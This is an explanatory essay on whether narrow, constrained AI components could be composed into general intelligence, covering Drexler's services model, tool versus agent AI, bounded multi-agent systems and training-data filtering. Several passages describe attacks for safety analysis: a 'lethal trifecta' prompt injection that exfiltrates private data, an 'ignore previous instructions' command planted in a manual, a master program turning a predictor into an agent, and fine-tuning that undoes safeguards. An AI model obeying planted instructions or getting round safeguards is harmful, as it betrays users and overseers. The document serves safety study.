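# Whether modular composition of constrained AI components could lead to general intelligence

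## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Modular composition is a proposed route to general intelligence. Developers would build many AI systems, limit each to a bounded task, and join them so that together they do the work of a single general system. Since the 2010s, AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether this could work and whether it would be safer than building one system that does everything.

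Suppose an engineer needs control software for a pump whose only manual is in Japanese, and wants a guarantee that the pressure will never exceed a set limit. A translation system turns the manual into English, a planner breaks the job into steps, a code generator writes the program, and a theorem prover checks that the program keeps the pressure within the limit. None of the four could do the job alone, and the translation system can only take in and return text. The question is whether adding a few hundred more such systems, for drug design, contract law, weather forecasting and so on, would produce a collection that could do everything a general intelligence does, or whether some tasks would always need one system with a wide understanding of the world.

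### Terms

General intelligence is the capacity to perform, or quickly learn to perform, the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Researchers disagree about whether to define it by performance or by the ability to learn. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance, as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good also defined his "ultraintelligent machine" by performance, as one that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person.

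In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objects that such definitions conflate learning with competence. People use "intelligent" for both a child who learns fast and an expert who performs well, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a system, freezing it, and releasing a version that performs without learning further. Drexler therefore treats generality as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

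The choice of definition changes what the pump engineer's collection has to achieve. Under the performance standard, someone could in principle test three hundred fixed systems against a list of human tasks. Under the learning standard, a fixed collection fails however large it is, because a task will eventually arise that none of its members covers. A collection can pass only if it can produce new members.

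A component, or module, is a separately built or separately run AI system with a defined input, output and task. A constrained component is one whose developers have deliberately limited what it knows, what it remembers, what it can do, what resources it can use, or which goals its training rewards. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, when some limit on its information, architecture, resources or available actions stops it from attaining all of them perfectly or without cost. A calculator is effectively optimal at the arithmetic it supports but bounded with respect to proving theorems. Because every real machine is bounded with respect to some goals, including the most general ones, Hyland and colleagues also require that people bound the components of a bounded multi-agent system on purpose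 and design the interfaces between them. They distinguish narrowness from weakness, since a narrow agent may be as good as possible within its small region of goals.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler acknowledged that nobody has a sharp definition. His working definition was that a system is an agent if it is best thought of as goal-directed and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets this definition, but in his view a translator does not, even one with superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, because it only turns one string of characters into another. The safety worry is about agents with open-ended, long-term goals, because almost any such goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The main alternative to a composed system is a unified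 agent, a single general system that plans, learns and acts across all tasks itself.

### Three meanings of "modular"

Writers on this subject use "modular" for arrangements that have little in common.

Parts can form inside one trained network. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, training shapes a set of sub-networks together with a router that sends each input to a few of them. Developers choose how many sub-networks there are, but usually not what each one does. This kind of modularity is no particular reason to think a system is safe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months, argues in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that if any part that does useful computation counted as a "service", each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. Drexler's model instead requires each service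 to perform a specific, known task.

Drexler instead means parts that people specify. He takes this approach from software engineering, where engineers define a part by its function and interface and leave the inside open. His examples of services include language translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer security and military strategy. He expects each to be a substantially distinct system that calls on narrower ones. A service may well contain a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the limits apply at the service's boundary.

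In a third arrangement, different owners build agents separately and the agents trade. Tomašev and colleagues describe networks in which agents pass tasks to one another or buy the skills they lack. Each owner can limit its own agent, but there may be no limit on the network as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that acquire general abilities without anyone planning it, because developers who build a modular system on purpose have the chance to add safeguards.

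People set constraints on specified services and on separately owned agents, but no one sets task limits for the specialists that emerge inside a trained network. Evidence that large networks develop such specialists is therefore barely relevant to the proposal.

### Four questions

The general question breaks into four, and they can have different answers:

- Is such a system possible? That is, can limited components, in some arrangement, perform the full range of human cognitive tasks?
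- Can it compete with a unified agent on cost, speed and quality?
- Do the limits on the parts limit the whole?
- Does the design help or hinder recursive improvement, in which AI contributes to the development of better AI, which then contributes more?

The least contested of these questions is whether modular composition could produce general intelligence at all. Hyland and colleagues point to firms and scientific communities, which accomplish what no single member could. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the members are people, who already have general intelligence.

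On the limits of the whole, Hyland and colleagues state the difficulty as a formula. Let P₁ to Pₙ be the local contracts that the n components satisfy, and let G be the property people want the whole system to have. Then in general

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

All the components can meet their contracts while the system still lacks G. In the pump example, suppose the manual gives pressures in one unit and the code writer's specification assumes another. The translation is faithful, the code meets its specification, and the proof is valid, but the pump still bursts. Hyland and colleagues accept that without theorems about when local guarantees still hold when components are combined, modularity remains an engineering rule of thumb and guarantees nothing about safety.

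The answers are also in tension. Ngo summarizes his objections as a dilemma: more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that rivals a unified agent. A critic can accept that a composed system is possible, as Ngo does, and still doubt that anyone will build one that is both competitive and safe.

### From the society of mind to tool AI

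The idea that intelligence might consist of unintelligent parts predates concern with AI safety. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is made of many simple processes that have no minds of their own. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which researchers developed from the 1980s on, connected separate memories and other fixed parts through a common cycle of rules. Their builders wanted to explain or reproduce a single mind, not to limit the parts for safety. Minsky also had a personal link to the later debate, as the chair of Drexler's doctoral committee. Drexler recalls that the two discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky told him to write up the ideas, which he did more than two decades later.

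Early writing on the dangers of AI started from a different picture. Good imagined a distinct machine that designs better machines, and wondered whether it would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this picture at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which centres on an agent that outperforms people in all areas and pursues its goal by acting on the world. Drexler's explanation for the picture's influence is that, while real AI was rudimentary, human beings were the only example of intelligence theorists had. In his account, they abstracted heavily from that example and arrived at the rational agent that maximises a utility function.

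Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption before Bostrom's book appeared. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make advanced AI "Friendly", meaning safe because of its goals. In May and June 2011 he debated this by phone and email with one of the institute's supporters, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results without acting on them, just as Google Maps plans a route but does not drive the car.

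He wrote the idea as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and keeps the action that scores highest. Then it shows the user that action and its predicted consequences. Only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could already do.

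That step worried Tallinn. He argued that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it and carries out the answers. He imagined one that keeps asking which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that the conversion was probably easy and that the predictor would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he thought the danger came from the people using it. In late May Tallinn argued that this "Google Maps AGI" was either a narrow system, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming, or a full question-answering oracle that seemed safe because the two of them were picturing it at work in a narrow domain. Karnofsky did not fully accept either description. He argued that evolution had produced the human prediction algorithm through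 millions of years of trial and error, so a machine might match it, run it on better hardware, and still be unable to improve it.

Karnofsky's 2012 critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is the standard statement of the distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, whereas an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose either mode wherever they can separate the calculation from the action. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky thought tool mode should be the default expectation for AGI, since practically all software of the time could run that way and usually did. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer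 Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which put it back among the oracles from which Karnofsky had tried to separate it.

The logical point has held up better than the forecast. Developers can still have a program print its plan instead of carrying it out. But they have since deployed many agents, from automated workflows to personal assistants, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, so it is no longer safe to assume that companies will sell AI in tool mode.

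### Drexler's services

Between December 2016 and November 2018, Drexler circulated a series of online documents, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published them as a single report in 2019. He defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), describes general intelligence as an expanding set of such services, including the development of new ones. He told an audience in 2018 that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI, and he avoided the term "AGI" because people who use it usually mean an agent.

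Karnofsky kept one general system and took away its power to act, whereas Drexler restricts the task and resources of every system and lets some of them act within those bounds. Tallinn's master program would obtain a great many translations by calling a translator. It might obtain much more by calling the whole collection of services, so attention shifts from the single component to whatever calls on all of them.

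Ngo sees a precedent in Drexler's earlier career. Drexler made his name in nanotechnology, where people associated him with self-replicating molecular machines, and he came to advocate "atomically precise manufacturing", in which factory-like equipment makes products that do not copy themselves. CAIS follows the same pattern, replacing a self-contained, self-improving superintelligence with a production process that makes stable products. The parallel explains much about where the idea came from, but it is poor evidence about AI, because nobody has built either kind of nanotechnology on a scale that would show which design prevails.

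Drexler uses the model both to describe how companies already develop AI and to recommend that they keep developing it that way. Readers can accept one claim without the other. Ngo, for example, doubts that the model accurately forecasts the period he worries about most, but he values it as a research agenda.

Drexler holds that services can supply everything people want from general intelligence, and that unified agents are optional. Hyland and colleagues want deliberate bounds on agents to become a founding principle of AI design, though they do not claim that bounded systems are always preferable. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork, in a network of agents none of which has it alone. Ngo expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before any single superhuman AGI exists, but thinks the first strongly superhuman AGI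 will most likely be an open-ended, agent-like system. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs confined to giving answers will lose out to AIs that act.

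## How an AI component can be constrained

A developer can keep a component from doing something by building it without the ability or by denying it the opportunity. When Drexler wrote his 2019 report, most AI systems did one kind of job, and much of his argument relied on components lacking abilities. Developers now routinely assign a broadly capable language model to a narrow job, so the safety of a composed system depends much more on limiting what its components have the opportunity to do.

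### Measuring a limit

Hyland and colleagues describe boundedness as an optimality gap: a bounded agent falls short of what an ideal agent with unrestricted resources could achieve. Suppose V\*(g) is the ideal agent's score on a goal g, and V(g) is the real agent's score. The gap is then

Δ(g) = V\*(g) − V(g)

A narrow component has a gap close to zero on a few goals and a large gap on most others. The designer of the translation system in the pump example wants a small gap on translating Japanese into English and a large gap on goals such as breaking into the pump's control network.

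To limit an AI component's ability, a designer has to know which resource that ability depends on. For example, one chess program might store the positions it has met, with the most successful move from each, and look up its reply, while another uses an engine that searches ahead. The lookup program improves with more memory and experience. The engine doesn't learn from the games it plays, but it searches deeper when given more thinking time. Capping thinking time would therefore weaken the engine and leave the lookup program as strong as before. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of bounded agents do not specify which limits would produce a chosen set of abilities.

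Their proposal, the bounded multi-agent system (BMAS), nonetheless builds on such limits. People should be able to tell what each agent can observe, infer and do, and what it is trying to achieve. The bounds are meant to stop any one agent from gaining enough capability, information and power to control the others. Some are hard constraints, such as a permission system or a fixed computing budget, which the agent cannot exceed. Others are soft constraints, such as a penalty for side effects, which discourage a behaviour without ruling it out.

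### Six kinds of limit

Developers can constrain an AI component's information, model size, memory, computation, permitted actions and training objective. These six kinds of limit come from Drexler's list of points at which developers can control a component from outside and from the hard constraints that Hyland and colleagues describe.

Drexler calls the limit on information "knowledge metering". A component cannot use a fact that is missing from its training data and inputs unless it can infer that fact. He argues that this protection extends to a whole system, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, however the components encode their messages. The limit is imprecise because capable systems can infer much that they were never given, but he points out that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit fails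 if a component is given the missing fact, which is a serious weakness in a composed system because components exist partly to supply one another with facts.

A smaller network can store less. Drexler suggests shrinking networks through distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. But limiting size is an imprecise way to control what a system can do. Google researchers trained one translation network on twelve language pairs, using the same 278 million parameters as their single-pair model, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Hyland and colleagues add that engineers usually use distillation and similar techniques to preserve abilities with fewer resources. A developer who wants to constrain a system would have to use them to remove abilities instead.

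Developers can also control memory by freezing a component after training and restarting it from the same saved state for every job. The component then cannot accumulate knowledge about its users or carry a plan from one job to the next. Giving it somewhere to keep notes between jobs removes this limit. For example, a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps, may save a file at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. The system as a whole then learns, even though the network inside it never changes. Within one long job, a frozen model can also learn about a subject that its training did not cover by reading about it.

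A cap on the time or computation an AI component can use in a single call rules out long searches, including searches for elaborate plans. But a program that can call the component ten thousand times, feeding each result into the next call, can still carry out a long search. More efficient algorithms also weaken a fixed cap, because the component can do more with the same time or computation.

Limits on permitted actions work by cutting a component's connections to data and other systems. Hyland and colleagues give the example of a company's AI assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages externally. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that lead the assistant to send the private data out. Removing any one of the permissions prevents this attack. Such limits are weaker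 when other systems act on a component's outputs. A component that may only write text can still write a program for another system to run, which is how Tallinn's master program of 2011 would have turned a predictor into an agent.

The training objective limits what a component tends to do. Developers can train a specialist on a focused curriculum, penalize it for using computation or causing side effects, or reward it for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Unlike a permission system, the objective does not restrict the component after training. It shapes behaviour on the training examples, and the component may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

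### A translator that knows about the world

Drexler uses machine translation to argue that a safe component can have broad knowledge. A translator that handled every text as well as a skilled person would need to understand chemistry, sport, cultural references and human motives, so developers have strong incentives to add such knowledge. Google's systems had already learned something about meaning from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers found that the network's internal encodings of sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the language.

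However much a translation system knows, its job is still to turn one text into another, after which the episode ends. The training data, objective and resource limits define this task implicitly, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system to it. Drexler thinks the danger depends on what people use knowledge for. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when a system drives a car or designs a city's transport, but sees enormous risks if an autonomous corporation uses a similar understanding to pursue profit without constraints.

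He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, which is a favourable case because a reader can judge a sentence as soon as it appears. Developers can therefore train a translator without rewarding it for later effects. People judge a transport plan, however, by its effects over years. Developers could keep the task short by training a planner to match expert reviewers' verdicts, but this would reward plans for looking good to reviewers. Training the planner on its plans' eventual effects would reward long-term influence on the world, which a bounded task was supposed to exclude.

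### Whether training for a task removes other abilities

Drexler argues that stronger optimization for a bounded task, meaning a more effective search for the system that scores best on it, produces systems that are less capable outside that task and so less dangerous. He claims that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a competitive racing car cannot carry a load of passengers. Theorists of AI risk have often assumed instead that stronger optimization produces more capable and so more dangerous systems.

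He argues that an off-task ability uses up parameters, training time and computation. If the objective penalizes their use, the best-scoring system will lack that ability, and stronger optimization brings the actual system closer to the best-scoring one. The same penalty discourages perverse plans, because searching for them also uses computation. Well-optimized components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". The penalty need not match the market price of computing, so developers can deliberately set it high to eliminate anything superfluous.

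This reasoning holds only if the other abilities are off-task and the objective penalizes them. Neither condition holds for large language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text. That text covers law, medicine, programming and much else, and competence in each of these improves some of the predictions. Almost nothing is therefore off-task, so optimization builds these abilities in, even though turning text into a prediction looks as bounded a task as translation.

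Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove abilities the narrow job does not need, although training on new material can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In a review of earlier work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Even methods designed to erase knowledge fail after a few steps of training by an adversary.

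The adversary may not need relevant training material to undo a constraint. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a general dataset unrelated to biological threats, quickly made it ineffective. If deliberate erasure is so easily undone, developers cannot expect ordinary training for a job to remove capabilities more reliably. Drexler's claim remains plausible for a system trained from scratch on narrow data with a tight budget, since a network that has only learned from images of roads, for example, will not be able to prove theorems.

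### General models in narrow roles

In 2023, Drexler revisited his report in light of language models. He acknowledged that a single general technology was translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions, whereas he had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. He took this as support for a modified version of his view, in which general abilities can serve focused roles and even make specialization easier. Developers fit a model to a role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts that set the context. He considered the resulting task focus flawed but still bounded.

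He also conceded that language models had shown how one system could hold a wide range of functions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that unified agents would be more complex to build, and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had supposed. He also acknowledged that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can, with the wrong prompt, play an AI that plans to conquer the world.

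In the pump example, the engineer might now use the same model as translator, planner and code writer, with different instructions for each role. The translator would then be able to write an exploit, though nobody would ask it to. If the Japanese manual contained a command to ignore previous instructions and write some code, the model might obey the command instead of translating it.

How well a role limits a model depends on what enforces it. If a prompt tells a model to do nothing but translate, the model's training determines whether it complies. A program that runs the model without a network connection and passes on only the translated text enforces part of the limit whatever the model does. Developers can set up role limits in minutes, vary them from job to job and tighten them when something goes wrong, but whoever controls the deployment can remove them just as fast. By contrast,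 someone who wants to restore a missing ability has to find training data and pay for the training, or supply the knowledge in some other way.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Since removing an ability after training works badly, several research groups have tried to prevent models from acquiring it. In one of the most thorough experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on the full data, and for others they removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon.

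Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The strict version dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final stage to a second model, which judged whether the content was of concern, and it removed 4.96% of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

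The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Scores on such tests can be misleading. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this one, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

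The filtered models also withstood tampering. They still resisted learning the excluded material when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it for 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run many more. They expect suitable data to be harder to obtain than additional steps are to run. Creating the question set and its accompanying documents had cost others more than $200,000.

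Rathi and Radford refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Models can learn from such small pieces of text. For example, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep it out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving their knowledge of biology.

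The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small compared with current leading models.

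For a composed system, the most important result is that a model whose training data was filtered to remove certain facts can still reason with those facts when they are supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, warns more generally that a model may acquire through search tools what its developers kept out of its training. Filtering therefore constrains a component in a composed system only if the components that retrieve documents for it withhold the same information.

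O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That limits the added danger from public documents. This point is less reassuring when another component has specialist knowledge that is hard to find, or can work such knowledge out.

### When useful and dangerous abilities overlap

Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of training documents, so a filter can find them. Some abilities are harder to isolate. A chemist's understanding of reactions applies to explosives as well as medicines, and a programmer who can find and repair a security flaw can usually exploit it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security work, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge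 from data that passed a filter as harmless.

A commercial release suggests how hard the separation can be. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

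The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The most likely explanation is that improving a model's general programming ability also improves its hacking, though the filter may also have missed relevant material. The timing of the filtering may have mattered too. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training, which included reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning. The Moonshot result shows that a developer can leave out the obvious material and still release a model that is strong at hacking. It does not show that filtering from the start would fail for hacking.

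Filtering is similarly weak against tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of their training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which require no precise knowledge. If they are right, developers can filter data to limit a component's knowledge but need other methods to limit its tendencies.

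Hyland and colleagues accept that useful and dangerous abilities may not be fully separable, and that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge serve both good and bad ends. They reply that harm usually requires several ingredients, which designers can still keep apart. They propose separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, access from communication, and proposal from approval. A component that can find security flaws might have no access to outside networks. A planner might have to submit its plan to a person or a separate component that could reject it. In high-risk areas, they would add monitoring and human oversight.

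O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without teaching it hazardous biology, store that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts. Legitimate researchers would get a capable assistant, while everyone else would get one that lacked the facts. The design relies on the model's ability to reason from supplied documents, the same ability that led to their negative result in the open-book test.

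Restricting what a component can connect to can work where one party controls the connections. It gives little protection once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone can then attach the missing database, network connection or executor. Only limits on the model's abilities remain when the weights are copied, and the available evidence suggests that these limits are weak for hacking. Even with full control, designers have to ensure that separated components cannot combine their powers by passing messages, and that the coordinating component does not end up with all the permissions.

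## Covering all tasks with narrow components

A collection of limited components needs a way to find the right one for each job and to cope with jobs that none of them can do. Drexler approaches both problems by treating every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each AI service covers a region of this space, like a tile. A service that only recognizes faces is a small tile, and one that handles many kinds of image is a larger one. The gaps between tiles are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet.

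### Matching tasks to services

Neural networks already use spaces like this. A network can turn an image, a sentence or a molecule into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in the space, and training puts similar items near one another. Researchers have also placed two kinds of item, recipes and photographs of food, in the same space, so that a search for the recipe nearest to a photograph finds instructions for the dish.

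Drexler suggests doing the same with tasks and services. A task's numbers might record whether the job involves vision or language, whether a scene is a city street or the surface of Mars, what kind of output the user wants, and how soon. A service's numbers would describe what it offers in the same terms. One common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a task vector t and a service vector s, it is

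cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It is usually close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions. Drexler describes the mechanism in prose. As a procedure, with a threshold and a test that he leaves implicit, it runs as follows:

1. Encode the new task as a vector t.
2. Find the service whose vector s is nearest to t.
3. If cos(t, s) reaches the threshold, run that service and return the result.
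4. If not, call a service that adapts existing systems or trains a new one by a known method. If the product passes its tests, add it to the map and run it.
5. If that fails, call a research and development service, which searches more widely for network designs, training methods and data. Test, add and run the product as before.
6. If that fails too, report that the system cannot do the task.

Suppose the engineer from the pump example has one request to translate another Japanese manual and a second to predict from the sound of a running pump when its seal will fail. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, but this example uses three, for language, sound and machinery. The translation request is (0.9, 0, 0.4), the seal request is (0, 0.7, 0.7), and the threshold is 0.8.

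| Service | Vector | Similarity to translation request | Similarity to seal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Speech transcription | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Maintenance scheduling | (0.3, 0, 0.9) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The translation request clears the threshold at step 3. The seal request does not, because its best match is a scheduling service that cannot process sound. At step 4, an adapting service might take the part of the transcription network that analyses audio and retrain it on recordings of pumps whose seals later failed. If too few recordings exist, the job passes to step 5, where a development service plans how to collect more. Drexler describes such services as broad tiles with a long delay, because the first user has to wait for the data and the training. Later users can go straight to the finished seal predictor, which has its own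 place on the map.

### Known tasks and new ones

Covering known tasks is the easier half of the problem. People already do them, so developers have examples to train on and some idea of what good work is. Searching a large catalogue is not a serious obstacle either. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a vector's hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million others within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

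New tasks are harder. Let T be the set of all tasks, C the tasks that existing services cover, and B the tasks for which the system can build a service. The system can handle C ∪ B, so it is fully general only if

C ∪ B = T

Any fixed catalogue leaves gaps, so the services that build other services must be able to cover every task outside it. If they could also reproduce what is already in the catalogue, the catalogue would save time and money but would not extend the system's range. The generality of the whole system therefore depends on the services that build other services.

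The map is also least reliable for new tasks, where the system most depends on it. Drexler expects that, with suitable training, the distance between a task and a service will predict how well the service performs, but that training requires records of past performance, and a new task has none. The seal request might be placed close to a service that identifies machines by their sound, which would return a confident but useless answer. The system would then never reach step 4, because it would not detect the gap.

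Drexler thinks the picture of tiles would remain useful even if other methods worked better than the matching method. He defends the method by arguing that deep learning already relies on similar operations. For example, a mixture-of-experts network learns to divide work among its own parts, and some classifiers learn a new kind of image from one example by storing its embedding with a label. These examples show that nearest-neighbour search is useful inside a trained system, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose between complete services for an unfamiliar job. In his 2023 review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler called the tiling scheme relatively flat and said that more stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice.

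### Whether the builder explains generality

A sceptic can object that this account moves general intelligence into one component without explaining it. Only a very capable system could carry out the instruction "Build a service for whatever is missing".

Drexler answers that theories of a unified agent have the same gap. They usually depend on an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning that lets the agent acquire any skill. The processes inside such an agent must do the same job as automated AI research. A theory of services could assume the same breakthrough and use it in a development service.

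This is a good reply to the claim that unified agents are the more plausible route, since both designs need the assumption. It does little to show whether narrow parts can produce generality, because the breakthrough might be a single system with a broad understanding of the world. The narrow parts would then depend on a part that was not narrow.

Drexler divides development into services that propose products, design them, implement them, criticize them, test them and upgrade them after release. When he wrote, software could already search for network designs and training settings, so part of this process was automated. But people generally used those tools after deciding what the task was and how to measure success. For the seal predictor, someone has to realize that a worn seal changes the sound, suspect that recordings from one model of pump will lead to wrong predictions on another,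 and decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed failure. Naming a service for each stage of development does not show that a bounded system can make these judgments.

### Learning without acting

A related worry is that a system able to build a service for any task would have to be able to do any task, and so would be a unified agent. Drexler's distinction between learning and competence answers much of this worry. In software, developing a capability means producing a system that has it, and the developer need not have it or gain it. None of the engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, before or after building it.

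People find the distinction between learning and acting unnatural because human learning changes the person who will later do the work. Each person also has to learn from a single life's experience, in the order it happens. Developers can pool the experience of thousands of running copies of an AI system, train an improved version in one place, and send it to every copy. One pump operator's unusual seal failure could then improve the predictor for everyone, without any deployed copy learning by itself. Drexler's 2023 review added that language models had made the separation clearer, since they learned a great deal from text without having to act.

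The system that learns can therefore be separate from the systems that act. For example, a service that develops pump controllers might have broad knowledge but no connection to a pump, while the controller it produces is connected to the pump and has only the knowledge it needs. In Drexler's view, several services together provide the general capacity to develop new services, so no single agent needs to have all of it.

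The separation works well when a job can wait while another system trains a service for it, but some jobs require learning on the spot. A crew repairing a leak in an unfamiliar plant, for example, learns from each failed attempt within minutes. A frozen component that had to send every surprise back for retraining might be too slow, and one that learned during the job would lose some of the predictability that freezing provides. The developer must also be able to judge the service it produces, which is easy for chess, where the rules determine who won, but much harder for planning a city's transport. Drexler's reply therefore shows that the developer need not act in the world, but leaves open how broad its understanding must be.

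### Whether enough skills amount to intelligence

Some researchers would not consider a system generally intelligent even if it had every skill. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator contains several efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot detect similarities between them or adapt them to do something new. They deny that a gifted mathematician is "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". In their view, intelligence means doing "more with less", by solving many problems with a few compact ideas and carrying those ideas across fields by analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect weakens with the square of the distance, and which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound.

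A map of finished services looks rather like that assemblage. In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that most human expertise does too. He proposes that general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts" made up of millions of specialized modules, each excellent in its own domain, with no common principles and only weak links between them.

His case relies on psychological experiments that show how rarely people use analogies. In 1980, Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along separate roads. They then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When they disguised the story as part of a memory test, 3 of 15 participants found the solution. When they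 told participants to use the story as a hint, everyone found it in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

Experts are also narrower than they look. Kilov cites studies in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and neurologists did poorly on heart cases. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an older one. Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but drew 3–3 with him a month later, in 1998, when both players had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov concludes that much of Kasparov's advantage came from calculation and familiar patterns. He argues that if people count such experts as intelligent, they should also count a machine that works the same way.

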